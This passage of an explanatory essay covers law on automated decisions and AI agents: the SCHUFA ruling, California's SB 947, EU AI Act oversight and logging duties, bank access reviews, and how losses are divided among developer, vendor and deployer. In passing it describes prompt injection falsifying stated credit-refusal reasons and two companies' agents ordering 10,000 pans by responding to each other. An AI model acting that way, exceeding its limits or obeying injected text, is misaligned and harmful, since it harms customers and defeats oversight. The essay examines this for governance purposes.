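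- There is a decision, in a sense broad enough to include a calculated score.
- It is based solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects on the person or affects her similarly significantly.

The third condition was met because the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information. So where a score plays a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision. Article 22 then prohibits the score unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. In all three cases she must have safeguards, including the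 right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

A Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary on the ruling notes that it is less clear that a score is a decision at all, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling sets no percentage, so a company can't calculate how often its staff must disagree with a score to keep it advisory. It also concerned three separate parties, and the argument about a gap is weaker when one company both produces the score and makes the decision. Still, automation bias could turn a score that a lender meant as advice into a decision under Article 22, without anyone at the lender choosing this.

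The United Kingdom has since changed its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. A person who approves a decision without thinking about it would probably not count as meaningfully involved. The Act permits more solely automated decisions than EU law does, subject to safeguards.

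California's rule concerns employees. The governor signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers systems that issue a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgment. It sets different duties depending on how far the employer relies on the system to discipline or dismiss someone:

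| How the employer uses the output | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Relies on it solely | The law prohibits this |
| Relies on it primarily | A person must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive a separate written notice |
| Cannot corroborate it, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading | The employer may not use it for the decision |

The employee can also ask for a description of her own data that the system used. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Employers therefore have a good reason to record what the reviewer looked at.

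The statute doesn't define "primarily", as the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out, so courts will probably have to. The article adds that the law gives employees no direct right to sue, although they may try to enforce it through another California statute. The penalty is $500 per violation, and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. In 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill, which according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

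The human check may be weak, because the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse scanner recorded an employee's breaks as absences, a reviewer using only the scanner's data would confirm the mistake. Personnel files and interviews, which the law also allows, would be more likely to reveal it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties directly on companies that supply or use high-risk systems. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, a preprint about agents in finance, describe the main ones on records and oversight:

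| Duty | Who must meet it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider, which supplies the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively and stop it, with stronger measures for more autonomous systems |
| Staff for oversight (Article 26) | Deployer | The people in charge have the necessary competence, training and authority |
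| Keeping logs (Article 26) | Deployer | The company keeps the automatic logs for at least six months |

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which was adopted on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex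 I, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime, and similar requirements will instead become part of the machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

An agent that answers customers and corrects kettle prices isn't high-risk under the Act. It would become high-risk if the retailer used it to rank job applicants in the EU or assess the creditworthiness of customers there. The Act exempts some systems in the listed high-risk areas if they only prepare for a human assessment or perform a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. Scoring a person's credit involves profiling, so a company can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by saying that the score only prepares for a human assessment.

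Six months is also far shorter than the six years that a customer in England and Wales usually has to sue for breach of contract.

### What banks already have to prove

Financial firms had to control and document access to their systems long before they used AI agents. Guda and colleagues describe agents they deployed in the United States to check applicants for a consumer credit product. The old process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two or three days for each. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers.

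In an access review, a firm lists what each account can do and asks whoever is responsible to justify it. The agents used service accounts with far more access than their tasks needed, and reviewers found permissions that no job description explained. Nobody had misused these permissions, but excessive access itself counted as a control failure. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. Detailed rules made under it in 2024 require financial firms to review access at least once a year, and every six months for systems that support critical functions. Firms must also limit shared accounts and keep users identifiable, so it would be hard to justify running an agent on a shared login.

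The same EU rules require separation of duties, so that nobody can combine permissions to get around a control. Guda and colleagues applied a similar principle to the agents' instructions by requiring a person to approve each policy document before the agents could use it. Approval delays kept an outdated policy in use, so the agents asked customers for checks that were no longer needed. Internal auditors, not attackers, revealed some of the most serious failures, including logs of tool calls that nobody could match to their cases.

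Attribution is strictest when a lender refuses credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) and its Regulation B, a US lender must give the applicant specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on how this applies to AI in May 2025, but the requirement remains in force. If one agent fetches documents, another assesses them and a third combines the results, the reasons may be scattered across all three. Guda and colleagues therefore attached one case number to every tool call. They add that if a prompt injection changes the outcome, it can make the stated reasons false, which breaks the rule even if nobody loses money.

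Trading rules go further and require an enforcement point. Under the market access rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, US brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, whether the orders come from people or software.

But US financial regulators' guidance on agents has gaps. On 17 April 2026, bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk but excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called novel and rapidly evolving. Banks have to rely on their general risk management for these. FINRA, which regulates brokers, covered agents in its 2026 oversight report. It suggested restricting what agents can do and held firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. The report describes FINRA's expectations but creates no new rules.

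### Dividing losses by contract

An agent usually involves three companies: the developer of the model, the vendor that builds a product around it, and the business that deploys the product, such as a retailer. The contracts between them determine how they divide the loss when something goes wrong. Those contracts don't bind the customer, who can still claim from the retailer.

Vendors' standard terms often cap their liability at one year's fees. As an illustration, suppose the retailer pays its vendor £30,000 a year, the vendor pays the model developer £6,000 a year for this service, and both contracts have such a cap. If a fault in the model costs the retailer £200,000 and breach of both contracts is proved, the vendor owes the retailer £30,000 and can recover £6,000 of that from the developer. The retailer then bears £170,000 of the loss, the vendor £24,000, and the developer, whose model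 caused it, £6,000 (3%).

The retailer may be able to challenge the cap on the vendor's liability. In England and Wales, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many such limits in a supplier's standard terms to be reasonable, but a contract with a foreign vendor may fall under another country's law. Before signing, the retailer can ask for a higher cap for data loss, notice before the model changes, access to logs, and help with investigations. A small company may get none of these from a large vendor.

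A contract can't transfer every duty. If the retailer puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the AI Act treats the retailer as the provider. Vendors can also face direct claims from people outside the contract. In *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, a vendor of hiring software. The judge accepted that the company itself, rather than its software, could be the employers' legal agent because they had allegedly delegated screening to it. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

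The EU will also make it easier for consumers to claim compensation from software makers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers only injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, so the retailer couldn't use it to recover the cost of a deleted order history.

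### Who should bear the loss?

People who think deployers should pay for losses argue that a deployer chooses the task, connects the tools and profits from the result. The deployer can also prevent many losses with little effort. For example, only the retailer can remove the delete permission from its agent's database account, which takes a few minutes. The retailer would have less reason to remove it if it could pass the loss to the model developer.

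Deployers can reply that they can't inspect the model. A developer can correct a fault once for thousands of customers, while each deployer would have to discover it separately. The developer can also spread the cost of rare accidents across all its customers. This argument is strongest where a model ignores a clear limit that its developer had claimed it would respect, and weakest where a deployer left a powerful credential in a file that the agent could read. But if developers had to pay for every loss, they would be insuring businesses whose permissions they can't see, and careful deployers would pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones.

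Negligence law can divide responsibility according to what each side could have prevented. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The calculation for human review is very similar. On the retailer's illustrative figures, reviewing a price change costs £1.50 and prevents £35 of losses, so skipping the review would look careless. Reviewing a routine email costs more than it saves. The retailer's spreadsheet could become evidence for or against it, although a court would also count losses to customers, which the retailer might have left out.

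Official advice can also be evidence of reasonable care. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises the cyber agencies' recommendations of 1 May 2026, such as giving each agent its own identity. The recommendations are not law, but if the retailer ignored them, a customer's lawyer could ask why.

Dividing a loss is harder when several organisations' agents cause it together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of system: those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and those on the open internet, where no central authority governs. In shared systems, failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation can control. For example, the retailer's agent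 and a supplier's agent might keep responding to each other until the retailer has ordered 10,000 pans, even though each company set sensible limits for its own agent. The two companies could agree beforehand that a person on each side must confirm orders above a certain size, and decide who pays if one of them skips the check. On the open internet, a company may have nobody to make such an agreement with.

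The customer with the £50 promise should not have to work out which company made the mistake. She can't see the contracts or the logs, so it is fairer for the retailer to pay her and then recover what it can from its suppliers. It may recover very little, and some insurers now exclude generative AI from their general liability policies, so the retailer may have to bear most of the loss.
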